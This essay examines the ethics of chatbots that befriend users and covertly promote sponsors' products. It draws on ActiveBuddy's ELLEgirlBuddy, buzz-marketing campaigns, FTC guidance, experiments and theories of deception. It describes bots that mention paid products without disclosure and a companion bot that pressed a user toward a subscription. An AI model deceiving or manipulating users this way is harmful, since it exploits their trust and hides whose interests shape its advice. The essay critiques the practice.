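# Undisclosed product promotion by friendly chatbots: does it matter that the friend is a machine?

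## A bot that makes friends and mentions products

Covert promotion means recommending or praising a product without revealing that someone pays for the mention or profits from it. Several companies now offer chatbots that remember past conversations, follow up on events such as a job interview, and reply as a friend would. Such a company can also have its chatbot covertly promote a product from time to time. The ethical question is whether this wrongs the user and, if so, how. It might be deception, a breach of trust, a conflict of interest, manipulation, or the intrusion of business into a conversation that seemed personal. The natural comparison is with a human friend who secretly takes a seller's money, and much of the argument is about how much the moral judgment changes when the friend is a machine.

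### ActiveBuddy and ELLEgirlBuddy

The question is older than today's chatbots. ActiveBuddy, an American start-up founded in 2000, wrote programs for the instant-messaging services that teenagers then used to talk after school. Its bots appeared in a user's contact list beside her real friends and replied to her messages. The best known, SmarterChild, launched in 2001. It looked up the weather, share prices and film times, and made small talk. More than 30 million people added it to their contact lists over its lifetime.

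ActiveBuddy also made bots for brands. Capitol Records had one called GooglyMinotaur to help sell Radiohead's album *Amnesiac*. In August 2001, Warner Bros. Records signed up for LindsayBuddy, which was to promote a 14-year-old singer's debut and send users to online shops (Naraine, 2001, *Warner Bros. Jumps on IM Promotion Train*).

ELLEgirlBuddy was a chatbot for the teen magazine *ELLEgirl*. *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots* (2005), by the Canadian criminologist Valerie Steeves and law professor Ian Kerr, gives the fullest description of the character. She was a red-haired sixteen-year-old who lived in San Francisco with her parents and older brother, liked kickboxing and French class, watched *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* and hoped to design handbags. Her favourite colour was periwinkle. The scriptwriters also gave her worries about her body, which made her a character other teenagers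 might confide in, and according to Steeves and Kerr, millions did. Users asked about her family, school and plans, and the program answered in character, occasionally suggesting that they read *ELLEgirl*.

According to Internet News' *IM Marketing Picks up Steam*, *ELLEgirl* credited the bot with an 83 percent rise in site traffic from January to February, and said that the first two weeks of March had brought 50 percent more subscription sign-ups than the whole of February. These are an advertiser's own figures, with no comparison group, so they are weak evidence that the bot's friendliness caused the increases. They are better evidence of what the magazine thought it was getting from the bot. It attributed the success to the bot's teenage "personality", and told the trade press that teens who went online to talk to ELLEgirlBuddy were "also talking to a friend".

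ActiveBuddy's ambitions went beyond magazines. Steeves and Kerr quote a statement that the company wanted its agents to become, "for all intents and purposes, actual friends" of the people who used them. Users would then give the agents' recommendations the same standing as "your recommendation to me that I buy a Volvo". Steeves and Kerr's notes cite an undated interview with Steve Klein, ActiveBuddy's chief executive, titled "ActiveBuddy and IM Advertising: A Quiet Revolution", but they cite it as a whole, so the words could be Klein's or the interviewer's. A car is expensive and hard to judge from the outside, and a friend's recommendation is useful partly because the friend, unlike the dealer, usually gains nothing from the sale.

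Klein responded to the charge of pestering people by saying that the last thing the company wanted was to wreck instant messaging with unwanted marketing, as spam had damaged email. The company described its method as "fully opt-in", meaning that users would receive branded material only after they had added the bot and started the conversation.

Chris Bray, a vice president of ActiveBuddy, offered a second defence that has lasted better, in an interview with the American radio programme *On the Media* (transcript published by WNYC Studios). Bray said that the agents were meant to deliver information and services, not to be online friends. That is hard to reconcile with the Volvo line, or with the magazine's remark about talking to a friend. The presenter, Brooke Gladstone, asked whether it was honest to sell things through a program that acted like the customer's friend, above all when the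 customer was young. Bray replied that the company did not "purport to be anything other than a machine", and that the agent explained what it was and what it was for when a user first said hello. Gladstone then pointed out that ELLEgirlBuddy told lonely teenagers it loved them if they said it first. Bray saw nothing wrong with that either, saying that it was a game and that there was not enough love in the world anyway.

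A girl who knows she is typing to a program may still not know who pays for what it brings up. Bray said the bots explained their purpose as well as their nature, but he gave no example of the wording. An explanation such as "I am here to sell you magazines" would have made the sales purpose clear. Gladstone's experience suggests the bots were less explicit. When she asked SmarterChild what a robot was, it replied by offering a T-shirt. Bray explained this as a way of keeping the conversation going when the program had no good answer.

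### The early critics

Academics were worried about such agents before ELLEgirlBuddy. Heckman and Wobbrock warned in *Put Your Best Face Forward* (2000) that convincing human-like agents could endanger online shoppers, because people may unconsciously treat them as competent, trustworthy and alive. They wanted developers to put the consumer's welfare ahead of technical brilliance.

In *Journal Articles*, an annotated list of his publications, Kerr describes "Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce" (2004) as a study of how artificial intelligence can simulate familiarity and create an illusion of friendship, sometimes to misdirect consumers. He also objected that the same friendly exchanges let companies watch their customers unnoticed, which undermines the consent that privacy law requires. Kate Darling, who reviewed the article for Jotwell's *Ian Kerr*, a memorial collection, reads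 Kerr as arguing that companies can exploit a friendship-like trust in bots in ways that go beyond the existing legal ideas of misrepresentation, undue influence and breach of privacy. If he was right, companies may wrong consumers in this way without doing any of those three things.

Steeves and Kerr applied the argument to children a year later. They described a cycle in which the bot's owner logs every conversation and uses the logs to make the bot better at imitating a friend, so that it draws out more personal information in the next conversation. ActiveBuddy said in its privacy policy that it collected information "in order to enhance your experience", an explanation Steeves and Kerr called disingenuous at best. They also found the opt-in defence weak, because a child who chooses to chat does not know that the company is building a profile of her, and so has not agreed to it.

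They also pointed to a Canadian consumer code under which sellers were not to exploit children's "credulity, lack of experience or sense of loyalty". They argued that a bot might plausibly do this when it offers stories about its family and its body in return for a child's own. They expected ActiveBuddy to reply that the child chose the topic. Yet they also describe ELLEgirlBuddy suggesting the magazine to users who had asked about something else, such as kickboxing.

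Much of this criticism concerns data and minors. If the bot keeps no profile and the user is forty, the privacy complaint no longer applies, and neither does the special protection owed to children. Part of Kerr's complaint remains, because a company would still be using the manner of a friend to sell a product.

ELLEgirlBuddy is an imperfect example of that remaining complaint, because the bot's name included the magazine's. A moderately alert teenager could guess why it promoted *ELLEgirl*. A more awkward example is a line that Steeves and Kerr reproduce from a *Los Angeles Times* report, in which the bot is chatting about making its own clothes and says "i use gap tees a lot". Nothing in their account suggests that the clothing chain Gap paid for this. Most likely a scriptwriter wanted the bot to sound like a sixteen-year-old. But the girl reading it had no way to tell this from a paid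 mention, which could have used exactly the same words.

### What counts as covert promotion

In this report, a *friendly bot* is a conversational program that builds an ongoing, personal-seeming relationship with its user. The category is wider than the "companion chatbot" of recent American law. As Rijo (2026) sets out in *Explaining companion chatbot*, California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Both states exclude customer-service bots and systems sold for efficiency. But a general assistant sold for efficiency can still remember that its user is training for a marathon and ask about her knee. Such an assistant counts as a friendly bot here, because its effect on the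 user matters more to the ethics of a product tip than how it is marketed.

The *deployer* is the company that runs the bot and decides what it is told to do. The *sponsor* is the seller who pays to have a product mentioned, and can be the same firm. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, described "Becky", an instant-messaging bot that promoted the Keebler biscuit brand. Becky picked recipes from a stock of more than seven hundred and reminded users to buy Keebler products. When a company's bot praises the company's own biscuits, no one pays for the mention, but it still counts as promotion because the company profits from it.

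A *material connection* is a payment, gift or other tie between the recommender and the seller that would affect how much weight a listener gives the recommendation. The term comes from American advertising regulation. It is straightforward to apply to a person, who both makes the recommendation and receives the money. A bot isn't paid, so the connection is between the sponsor and the deployer, who passes the sponsor's wishes on to the bot as an instruction. *Disclosure* means telling the listener about the connection at the start of the relationship, at each mention, or both.

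In these terms, covert promotion is a recommendation with an undisclosed material connection behind it. A recommendation can meet this definition even if the product is excellent, every claim about it is true, and the listener is better off for buying it. Covert promotion also doesn't require a friend. Steeves and Kerr report that a 14-year-old called Jenna took a personality test on the website Emode, learned that she valued her image, and received a recommendation to visit a dieting site that advertised with Emode. If nothing on the page marked the recommendation as advertising, it was covert promotion. A friendly bot differs from the quiz because it makes its recommendation after months of acquaintance.

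Three similar practices are easy to confuse with undisclosed promotion by a friendly chatbot. One is the labelled advert, which may appear in the middle of a chat and be just as persuasive, but is clearly identified as advertising. Kerr once talked to Nicole, a bot that introduced itself as a "virtual representative" of the software firm NativeMinds. When he told the bot it was totally cool, it thanked him and offered to tell him more about NativeMinds and its products. He found the bot pushy, but its introduction had made clear that it represented the company.

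Product placement puts a brand into the scenery. On Candystand, a games site owned by the food company Kraft, children bowled a virtual ball into a group of Lifesavers sweets. Placement can be as undisclosed as covert promotion, and critics object to it for that reason, but it doesn't involve advice. Nobody on Candystand listened to a child talk about her day and then told her what to buy. The line about Gap T-shirts is a borderline case, since it is partly scenery and partly a tip.

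Finally, an unpaid preference has no material connection behind it. People like some brands better than others and say so. A language model may also name one brand more often than its rivals because that brand appears more often in the text it learned from. That can be a fault, and a user might fairly want to know about it, but nobody has bought the mention. The same sentence in the same conversation can be an unpaid preference or a covert promotion, depending only on whether there is a material connection that the listener cannot see.

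Products on the market today come close to covert promotion but, on the public evidence, don't quite reach it. General chatbots already carry labelled adverts, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026. That spring Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, a law article that argues for keeping commercial and personal conversation apart, found that companion bots had "not yet fully or explicitly" built conversational advertising into their business. The nearest case in the article is a companion bot that promoted its own subscription. The researcher Claire Boine installed Replika and set it to friendship mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, it wrote that it missed her and wanted to send a selfie. The picture was suggestive but blurred, and she had to subscribe to see it clearly. By September 2026 the commercial pressure appeared to have grown. Rijo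 reports that fewer than 5 percent of companion-app users pay for a subscription, and that firms such as Kontext and Taboola now sell advertising inside chatbot conversations, although the research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80 percent of American AI advertising in 2026 to run beside AI content and outside the chat. These firms sell advertising space, which a developer can label. No well-documented example of a companion praising a sponsor's goods in its own voice seems to have surfaced by December 2026. Figueroa's observation therefore probably still holds, though covert promotion, when it works, leaves outsiders very little to find.

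### Six cases

A simple example can be used to compare a human friend with a machine. Dana tells Sam, a friend of several months, that her feet are sore. Sam says that a certain brand of running shoe might help, and that many people who stand all day at work like it. Sam may be a person or a friendly bot, and may be unpaid, secretly paid or openly paid, which gives six cases.

| | Unpaid | Secretly paid | Openly paid |
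|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam is human** | Sam thinks well of the shoes and gets nothing for saying so. | The shoe company pays Sam for mentions. Sam keeps quiet about it. | The shoe company pays Sam for mentions. Sam tells Dana so while recommending the shoes. |
| **Sam is a bot** | The program comes up with the brand, and nobody has paid for that. | The shoe company pays the deployer, which instructs the program to mention the brand. Dana hears nothing of this. | The shoe company pays the deployer, and a notice with the recommendation tells Dana so. |

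Everything else stays the same. What Sam says about the shoes is true, the shoes are decent and the price is fair. In each of the bot cases, Dana knows that Sam is a program, because the deployer told her on the first day and has never pretended otherwise, so ActiveBuddy's defence is granted. The example doesn't specify whether the money changed which brand Sam named, because Dana couldn't find that out either.

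Most people at first see nothing to discuss in the case of the unpaid human, since friends pass on tips like this all the time. If the shoes pinch, Dana may tease Sam about it.

By contrast, Dana would mind if she found out that Sam had been secretly paid to recommend the shoes, probably even if they had cured her feet. She might also start to wonder about Sam's other recommendations, such as the restaurant.

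When the human Sam is open about being paid, the reaction is milder, though still a little uncomfortable. Dana can take the payment into account when deciding whether to follow the tip. Few people would say Sam had wronged her, though she might start seeing less of Sam if it happened every week.

The unpaid bot also seems harmless, and perhaps useful. Some users would wrongly suspect a payment because a company runs the bot.

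The openly paid bot looks like an advert in a chat. Many people put up with adverts in exchange for a free service and would put up with this one. Others would find it distasteful that the notice arrived just after Dana said she was in pain.

Some people's first reaction to the secretly paid bot is that Dana has been cheated just as she was by the secretly paid human, since she heard the same words in the same friendly tone and again wasn't told about the payment. Others find the complaint naive, because the bot was always a company's product and companies sell things. Even those who side with Dana may be unsure whom she should be angry with. Sam received nothing and had nothing to hide. The deployer took the money, but Dana had never thought of the deployer as her friend.

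## Human friends who are secretly paid to recommend

In the early 2000s, American marketing firms recruited hundreds of thousands of ordinary people to praise products to their friends and relatives, and many of the recruits didn't disclose the arrangement. Those recruits resemble Sam, the secretly paid human, except that they usually received free samples instead of money. That difference helps show how much of the wrong comes from the payment and how much from the secrecy.

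### BzzAgent and Tremor

*The Hidden (in Plain Sight) Persuaders*, a *New York Times* article (Walker, 2004), describes a campaign to promote Al Fresco chicken sausage. A Boston company called BzzAgent sent 2,000 volunteer "agents" coupons for free sausage and tips on how to talk it up. For three months the agents served it to friends, asked shop managers why they didn't stock it, and sent BzzAgent written reports on how people reacted. One agent thought that "my dad will most likely buy the garlic". Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2004, agents brought the sausage to barbecues in Michigan, Philadelphia and Long Island for the host to grill, and almost nobody else there knew about the campaign.

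BzzAgent accepted everyone who signed up, and by late 2004 it had more than 60,000 agents. A client paid $95,000 for twelve weeks and a thousand agents, but the agents received no cash. They got the product and earned points towards prizes, though only about a quarter of them ever collected a prize. Dave Balter, the founder, had assumed that rewards would be the attraction, but the agents told him otherwise when he asked. Karen Bollaert, an agent in Brooklyn, said that she enjoyed trying things before they reached the shops and that a good tip helped people. In busy periods she spent five to ten hours a week on it. When a relative at her grandfather's wake told her how well she looked, she partly credited No Puffery, an eye gel she was promoting.

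Tremor, a division of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, had 240,000 teenagers doing much the same. It was more selective than BzzAgent, accepting 10 to 15 percent of applicants and looking for well-connected ones. Its chief executive, Steve Knox, told Walker that most teenagers had 25 or 30 names on their instant-messaging buddy lists, while a Tremor member might have 150. ActiveBuddy's bots had joined the same kind of list. Members received free products and previews, and sometimes a small cheque for answering surveys or sitting in a focus group. After Tremor showed her the new television series *Lost*, Janet Onyenucheya, a member in New York, went home and immediately told her five closest friends about it.

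Neither firm required its recruits to reveal the connection. BzzAgent told its agents they didn't have to hide it, but Walker found that most of them hid it most of the time. Bollaert said it seemed more natural "if people don't think I'm trying to push a product". Procter & Gamble's spokesman, Terry Loftus, said the company's volunteers did not have to disclose their relationship with it (Shin, 2006, *FTC Moves to Unmask Word-of-Mouth Marketing*).

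BzzAgent's written guides sometimes suggested that agents ring a bookshop and pretend to have forgotten the title of the book they were promoting. Jason Desjardins, who ran the dairy section of a New Hampshire supermarket, made such a call after rehearsing it for a quarter of an hour. He told a small lie, whereas the guest with the sausages only left something out. BzzAgent later changed its policy, and Buzzsaw's *Exploring the increasingly popular form of invisible advertising* (2010) describes agents who had to disclose their relationship with the marketer.

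### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

In October 2005 Commercial Alert, an advertising watchdog in Oregon, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, to investigate buzz marketing. It accused companies of "large-scale deception" and called the failure to disclose "fundamentally fraudulent", according to Adland's *Commercial Alert Asks FTC to Investigate Buzz Marketing*. It focused on Tremor and its teenagers, but ClickZ's *Watchdog Calls on FTC to Investigate Tremor* reports that it also named BzzAgent. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a free-market legal group, defended the industry. It told the FTC that unpaid consumers who tell their peers about new products deceive nobody by not mentioning the marketing programme, according to WLF's *In re Word of Mouth Marketing*.

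Mary Engle, the FTC's associate director for advertising practices, replied to Commercial Alert in December 2006. The blog post *Google Paid Links and the FTC Staff Letter on WOM* reproduces her letter. She declined to issue guidelines and said that the staff would look at cases one by one. But she also applied the agency's existing guides on endorsements to friends. Under those guides, the audience must learn of any material connection that they would not reasonably expect. (A film star in an advert usually needs no disclosure, because everyone assumes a fee.)

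Engle gave the example of a man who tells his friends how good the speaker on his new phone sounds while a marketer is paying him to talk about it. Friends who don't know about the payment may give his opinion more weight than if they knew, and she wrote that his silence would then appear to be deceptive unless the context revealed the relationship. The phone's speaker may sound as good as he says, but his friends are wrong about his independence. Tushnet's *Attention Must Be Paid* treats this as a different kind of deception from ordinary false advertising.

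The letter was less helpful about the typical recruit, who received a free sausage but no fee. Engle noted that some marketers gave people samples, coupons or inside information, and that Commercial Alert had not said whether it counted these as payment. Both sides could therefore keep their positions. Loftus maintained that the volunteers received no compensation, while Gary Ruskin, who ran Commercial Alert, told Shin that marketers like Procter & Gamble now had to have their recruits admit to "shilling". A blogger who heard Engle speak at an industry meeting that week reported, in *FTC Response on Word of Mouth Marketing Regarding Disclosure* (2006), that for unpaid recruits the answer depended on whether payment would change how much weight consumers gave the endorsement.

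That test is sensible, but it may focus on the wrong fact. For an unpaid agent, the assignment was more embarrassing than the free product. A packet of sausages costs a few dollars, and few hosts would discount a friend's praise because the packet was free. They would probably be more disturbed to learn that the friend had brought it as part of a company's campaign and would write up their reactions afterwards.

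### Deception, intrusion and the use of friends

Martin and Smith (2008), in *Commercializing Social Interaction*, accept that many unconventional campaigns are clever and harmless. They object to what they call stealth marketing, in which the marketer hides the company's connection to the message. Such marketing deceives people, and it can also intrude on them and exploit their social relationships. A campaign may deserve some of these objections more than others.

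In 2002 Sony Ericsson hired 60 actors to pose as tourists and ask strangers to take their picture with its new camera phone. The strangers therefore misunderstood who was asking and why, and the company took advantage of their willingness to help. They lost only a minute and perhaps a little of their readiness to help the next tourist. Because the actors had no relationship with the strangers, they had less to exploit than a secretly paid friend would.

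Intrusion means that people encounter selling where they had no reason to expect it and cannot easily get away from it. Walker explains that companies turned to word of mouth partly because viewers had learned to skip television adverts. People can't skip a conversation with a cousin at a barbecue in the same way. This objection applies even when the promotion is disclosed. If Bollaert had told her relative at the wake that she was promoting the eye gel for a campaign, she would not have deceived anyone, but the remark would have been even more out of place.

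The exploitation objection is that the seller uses goodwill that the friends built up for other purposes. A host tries the sausage a guest recommends because refusing would be rude, and believes the praise because the guest has been honest about other things. Matthews and Kennett (2008) argue in *What's the buzz?* that the dispositions that let friends become close also make them especially vulnerable to such marketing, and that it corrupts both the friendship and the person promoting the product.

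Desjardins told a few people about his work for BzzAgent. Some thought it sounded exciting, but others said they felt "used". One friend, whom he had tried to recruit, began asking "Are you buzzing me?" when he was enthusiastic about something. The friend knew about the programme but not which recommendations came from it, so had to wonder about all of them.

Sellers may not need close friendship for the method to work. Walker describes a field study by business-school professors David Godes and Dina Mayzlin of a BzzAgent campaign for a restaurant chain. They found that word of mouth spread more effectively through acquaintances than through close friends. BzzAgent's agents, few of whom had heard of the chain before, also spread the word better than its loyal customers, who had probably already told everyone they knew. Exploiting a close friend may therefore be a serious wrong even if it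 doesn't produce most of the sales.

Balter argued that people already talk about the things they love, and that his company only gave this talk some form in order to measure it. Agents chose their own campaigns and were free to say that a product was awful. Gabriella, a New Jersey accountant who pushed Al Fresco on friends, grocers and a local priest, insisted that it was the best sausage around. If she was right, her friends got a good and sincere tip. The marketing writer Seth Godin, a client of BzzAgent, thought this quite different from hiring models to order a particular vodka in a bar, which he called dishonest.

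This is a good answer to the charge that the agents were lying about their opinions, but a weaker defence of their independence. Walker read hundreds of agents' reports and found hardly any outright dissatisfaction with a product. Agents tended to join campaigns that interested them, and most products on sale are decent, but he also suggests that getting a product as a gift made agents like it more. In an experiment by a psychologist at the University of Louisville, people who knew they would keep an insulating tube for cold drinks rated it above the other eight objects in a set, while people who would keep nothing rated all nine the same. Gabriella may have sincerely liked the sausage, partly because she got it free.

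The defence also doesn't explain why the agents kept quiet. If they had nothing to be ashamed of, they could have mentioned BzzAgent in half a sentence. Bollaert explained that people might then think she was pushing something. She therefore expected them to hear the recommendation differently if they knew, which is a reason to tell them.

### How people judge a rewarded recommendation

In *Sales and Sincerity* (2008), Tuk, Verlegh and colleagues tested students' reactions to this sort of recommendation in a pilot study and two experiments. They started from the idea that people apply different rules to different relationships. Classmates trade favours and keep them roughly in balance, while buyers and sellers think in terms of prices. A friend who earns money from a recommendation mixes the two sets of rules.

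In the pilot, 116 students imagined that a stranger called Frank approached them at lunch, praised a magazine and gave them a coupon for a cheap trial subscription. They then noticed that he would get 10 percent of the price of each new subscription. Some read that Frank worked for the magazine, others that he was a fellow student. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated his behaviour as more inappropriate when he was a student (3.77) than when he worked for the magazine (3.17). This fits the idea that money is less appropriate between peers. But both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so even the student's commission did not seem very inappropriate to them.

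The first experiment used a story about Paul, a student the reader doesn't know but has to work with on an assignment. Paul brings a useful magazine, is enthusiastic about it and gives the reader his copy. At home the reader finds a coupon with Paul's name already on it, which promises him €10 in vouchers for each new subscriber. Before reading the story, the 103 participants did a word puzzle containing either shopping words, such as "price", or words from student life, such as "lecturer". The researchers hoped this would put them in a commercial or a friendly frame of mind without their noticing. While reading, participants also had to remember either one digit or eight, which left them less attention for the story when there were eight.

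| Digits to remember | Words in the puzzle | Paul's sincerity (1–7) | Interest in the offer (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Shopping | 4.67 | 3.61 |
| Eight | Student life | 4.03 | 4.65 |
| One | Shopping | 4.05 | 4.64 |
| One | Student life | 4.33 | 4.38 |

Among the distracted students, those in the friendly frame thought Paul less sincere but were more interested in the magazine. Tuk and colleagues say this is because people are used to turning down salespeople but not classmates. Among the students with only one digit to remember, the frame made no significant difference. Students who thought Paul more sincere were hardly more interested in subscribing (the correlation was 0.10). If that holds outside the laboratory, a company can profit from a recommendation even when it makes someone think less of the friend who gave it.

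The word puzzle is the weakest part of this evidence. Experiments that try to shift later judgments with a few words have often failed to replicate, and this one had only about 23 students per group after the researchers excluded those who forgot their digits.

The second experiment tested secrecy more directly. All 147 students did the student-life puzzle and read about Paul, but in one version he mentioned that he would get €10 if they subscribed. In both versions, students then found the coupon, which revealed the payment. Students with attention to spare rated Paul's sincerity at 4.83 if he had told them and 3.73 if he hadn't, a gap of more than one standard deviation. Among students who had to remember eight digits, the ratings were 4.53 and 4.21, which were not significantly different. The researchers left out 28 students who had missed the reward or misremembered whether Paul had mentioned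 it, but the pattern was the same with everyone included. Whether Paul disclosed the payment made no significant difference to students' interest in subscribing.

Paul was paid the same in every version, so his silence must account for the lower rating. The design can't show how much the payment itself lowered his rating, because no version had an unpaid Paul. He was also a near stranger, and people might judge a close friend's silence more harshly or excuse it more easily.

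According to Shin, a 2005 survey of 800 consumers by the research firm Intelliseek found that 29 percent of those aged 20 to 34 and 41 percent of those aged 35 to 49 would be unlikely to trust another recommendation from a friend after learning that the friend had been compensated for one. Tuk and colleagues cite this as showing that consumers are unlikely to trust such a friend. That is too strong, because most people in both age groups did not say so, and many seem willing to forgive a hidden payment even though they mind it.

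### Four harder cases

A referral discount is the mildest of these. Sam recommends a phone company that takes $20 off Sam's bill for every friend who joins. Hardly anyone would object if Sam said "use my code and we both get something off". But if Sam keeps quiet and Dana later sees the offer on the company's website, she has some reason to be annoyed, although the $20 is the same. This suggests that the secrecy is most of what is wrong here.

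Even an open reward has some effect. *Receiver responses to rewarded referrals* (Verlegh, Ryu and colleagues, 2013) proposes that rewards put people off a referral because they suspect an ulterior motive. Customers may sense this, since W. P. Carey Magazine notes that people might worry that such schemes could compromise their friendships. A referral discount also gives Sam a stronger reason to push than BzzAgent gave Gabriella, because Sam earns nothing unless Dana signs up, while Gabriella kept her free sausages whether or not her friends liked them.

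Suppose Sam sends Dana to a shoe shop owned by Sam's sister, and gets nothing for it. Dana would still want to know about the connection, and Engle lists a seller's close relatives among the people whose connection may bias their views. A recommendation can therefore mislead without any payment. Close friends usually know about each other's sisters, so Sam may have hidden nothing. If Dana doesn't know, saying "it's my sister's place" would be enough, and forgetting to say it is a small fault.

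Most people would probably forgive Sam for this more readily than for taking the shoe company's money, even if the advice were equally biased. Wanting a sister's shop to do well is part of Sam's own life, and Dana might be glad to help. The shoe company is an outsider that has paid to get into their conversation. Payment seems to matter morally, apart from its effect on the advice.

Home sales parties use friendship to sell, but not secretly. At a Tupperware party, a host invites friends round, a seller demonstrates plastic containers, and the host typically gets a gift that depends on what the guests buy. If the invitation makes all this clear, nobody is deceived. Guests may still buy a container they don't want because they like the host and would feel mean leaving with nothing. Their complaint is that the friendship was used to pressure them. That complaint is weak if the party happens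 once a year and the host is relaxed about refusals, but much stronger if she keeps count of who bought what. If the host had invited everyone to "drinks" and then brought out the containers, she would have deceived them as well.

The view that covert promotion is always wrong is hardest to defend when the paid friend would have made the same recommendation anyway. Suppose Sam has worn the same running shoes for years and recommends them to everyone with sore feet. Then the maker secretly starts paying Sam $50 a month to keep recommending them. Sam tells Dana about the shoes in exactly the words Sam would have used without the money. The shoes help, so Dana is better off for taking the advice.

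But only Sam has grounds to believe that the money changed nothing, and even Sam may be mistaken, because people tend to like things more when they get them free. Dana would have wanted to take the payment into account, and Sam could have mentioned it in a few words. If Sam left it out because knowing might have changed how Dana listened, Sam wronged her, however good the shoes are. The wrong is modest, and an apology might well mend it. It would be more serious if Sam had also known of a cheaper pair that would suit Dana better and hadn't mentioned it because of the $50.

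## Deception when every product claim is true

Everything Sam says about the shoes can be true, and Dana can be glad she bought them, so a defender of covert promotion could conclude that nobody deceived her. The FTC's staff thought a paid friend's silence would appear deceptive, but they were applying an advertising rule. Someone could accept that rule and still doubt that true statements deceive in the ordinary moral sense. Whether they do depends on what deception is, and on who would be doing the deceiving when the speaker is a program.

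### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition: to lie is to tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By chance, the comrade is there. On this definition, the prisoner lied because he believed his statement was false, even though it was true.

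A speaker can also deceive with a statement she knows to be true. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. John assumes that her remark is relevant to his question, so he takes it as a no.

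The philosopher Paul Grice used the term *implicature* for what a speaker conveys in this way without stating it. He explained it by people's expectations in conversation, such as that the other person will be informative and keep to the point. Mary exploits those expectations. Many philosophers, including Jennifer Saul, who has written a book on the subject, say that Mary misleads John without lying to him. Some would also call it a lie.

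People can also deceive by omission. Joseph Ellin, in a passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. Being misled in this way is different from being ignorant. In Mahon's example, a person may not know the capital of Estonia, or may wrongly believe that it is Riga. Keeping someone ignorant may be unkind or unfair, but it is doubtful that it counts as deceiving them. Sam's silence about the shoe company therefore counts as deception only if Dana believes something that the payment makes false.

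Suppose Sam tells Dana, "These shoes fixed my friend's sore feet." If Sam is human and has such a friend, the statement is true. But if the shoe company is secretly paying Sam, it is also misleading, because it suggests that Sam is mentioning the shoes only because Dana's feet hurt. If Sam made the friend up, the statement is a lie, even if the shoes work. If Sam is a bot, the statement is false however good the shoes are, because a bot has no friend with sore feet. A careful deployer would instead have the bot say only that many people who stand all day like the brand.

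"I love these" is a less clear case. A bot has never worn shoes, so the sentence looks false, but a user who knows she is talking to a program may not take it literally. Mahon describes a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" when both understand this to mean that Madam would rather not see him. The servant isn't lying, because he isn't trying to get the visitor to believe the literal words. Dana may similarly take "I love these" to mean something like "these are a good choice for you". This only partly helps the deployer, because the bot has still conveyed something about why it named these shoes, and that may be false too.

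### The argument, premise by premise

The case for calling covert promotion deceptive can be set out like this:

1. In friendly conversation, a recommendation conveys that the speaker chose it for the listener's sake.
2. The deployer knows this.
3. When a sponsor has paid for the mention, what the recommendation conveys is false.
4. The deployer intends the listener to rely on it, or expects that she will.
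5. So the deployer deceives the listener, although no claim about the product is false.

We can test what a recommendation conveys by adding the missing information. If Sam said, "Try these shoes, and by the way the company pays me to bring them up", Dana would probably feel that Sam had taken something back. Sam would not have withdrawn any claim about the shoes, so the recommendation itself must have conveyed something about why Sam was making it. The timing also matters. Dana had just said that her feet were sore, so she would naturally hear the tip as a response to that. If a bot remarked unprompted that a brand had released a new colour, the premise would be much weaker.

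The claim that the message "chosen for your sake" is false needs some repair, because a tip can be motivated by both a payment and concern for Dana's feet. A deployer might let its bot mention the sponsor's shoes only to people who would benefit from them. The message would then be partly true, since the bot would in a sense have picked the shoes for her. The same difficulty arises with a human Sam who is paid but would have recommended the shoes anyway. But the argument needs only a weaker implicature, that nobody has paid for this mention. This is false whenever there is a sponsor, and Dana would want to know about the payment.

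A deployer is better placed than a human friend to find out whether the money made any difference. It can run the same conversation a thousand times with the sponsor's instruction and a thousand times without, and count how often the brand comes up. If the counts matched, the deployer could honestly say that the payment hadn't changed the advice, but the sponsor might then see no reason to pay.

The premise about the deployer's knowledge is usually easy to accept. ActiveBuddy openly hoped that users would treat its bots' recommendations like a friend's. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by an American consumer group, quotes Michael Atleson, a lawyer at the FTC, who wrote that many businesses are interested in generative AI's "built-in advantage of tapping into unearned human trust". A company that designs a bot to seem like a friend can't easily claim not to know how people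 interpret its advice.

A deployer could more easily dispute the premise about intention. It could say that it wanted to sell shoes and had no wish for Dana to believe anything about payments. Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional, and use "mislead" for the wider class that includes accidents. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan disagree, and count both unintentional deception and allowing a person to acquire or keep a false belief. If deception must be intentional, a deployer that had never thought about the matter would have misled Dana without deceiving her.

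This excuse will soon fail in practice. A deployer has to tell its bot how to handle the sponsor's product, and if the instructions include "do not mention the sponsorship", they record the intention to conceal in writing. With a human recruit, someone would have to infer that intention from his behaviour.

A regulator who only checked whether the shoes were as the bot described them would miss all of this. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that regulators of generative AI in general have concentrated on factual accuracy and so have trouble with output that passes accuracy checks but misleads people in other ways.

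### What a friendly bot can hide

A bot can hide that it is a machine, that it doesn't care about the user, or that someone has paid for what it recommends. ActiveBuddy said in its defence that its bots never purported to be anything but machines, which addresses only the first of these. Public Citizen argues that even a clearly labelled bot can lead people to believe there is a sentient mind behind it, for example by expressing emotions, offering opinions or telling personal anecdotes. So Dana may know that Sam is a program and still think that Sam is fond of her.

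Dana could also give up that belief and still be deceived about the payment. Hardly anyone thinks that a satnav cares about its driver, but a driver would be annoyed to learn that hers had been choosing routes past a chain of petrol stations because the chain paid the manufacturer. She was relying on it to choose the best route for her, and she could do that without believing it cared. A chatbot's friendliness may make this kind of deception more effective, and it may add a separate wrong, but the deception doesn't depend on it.

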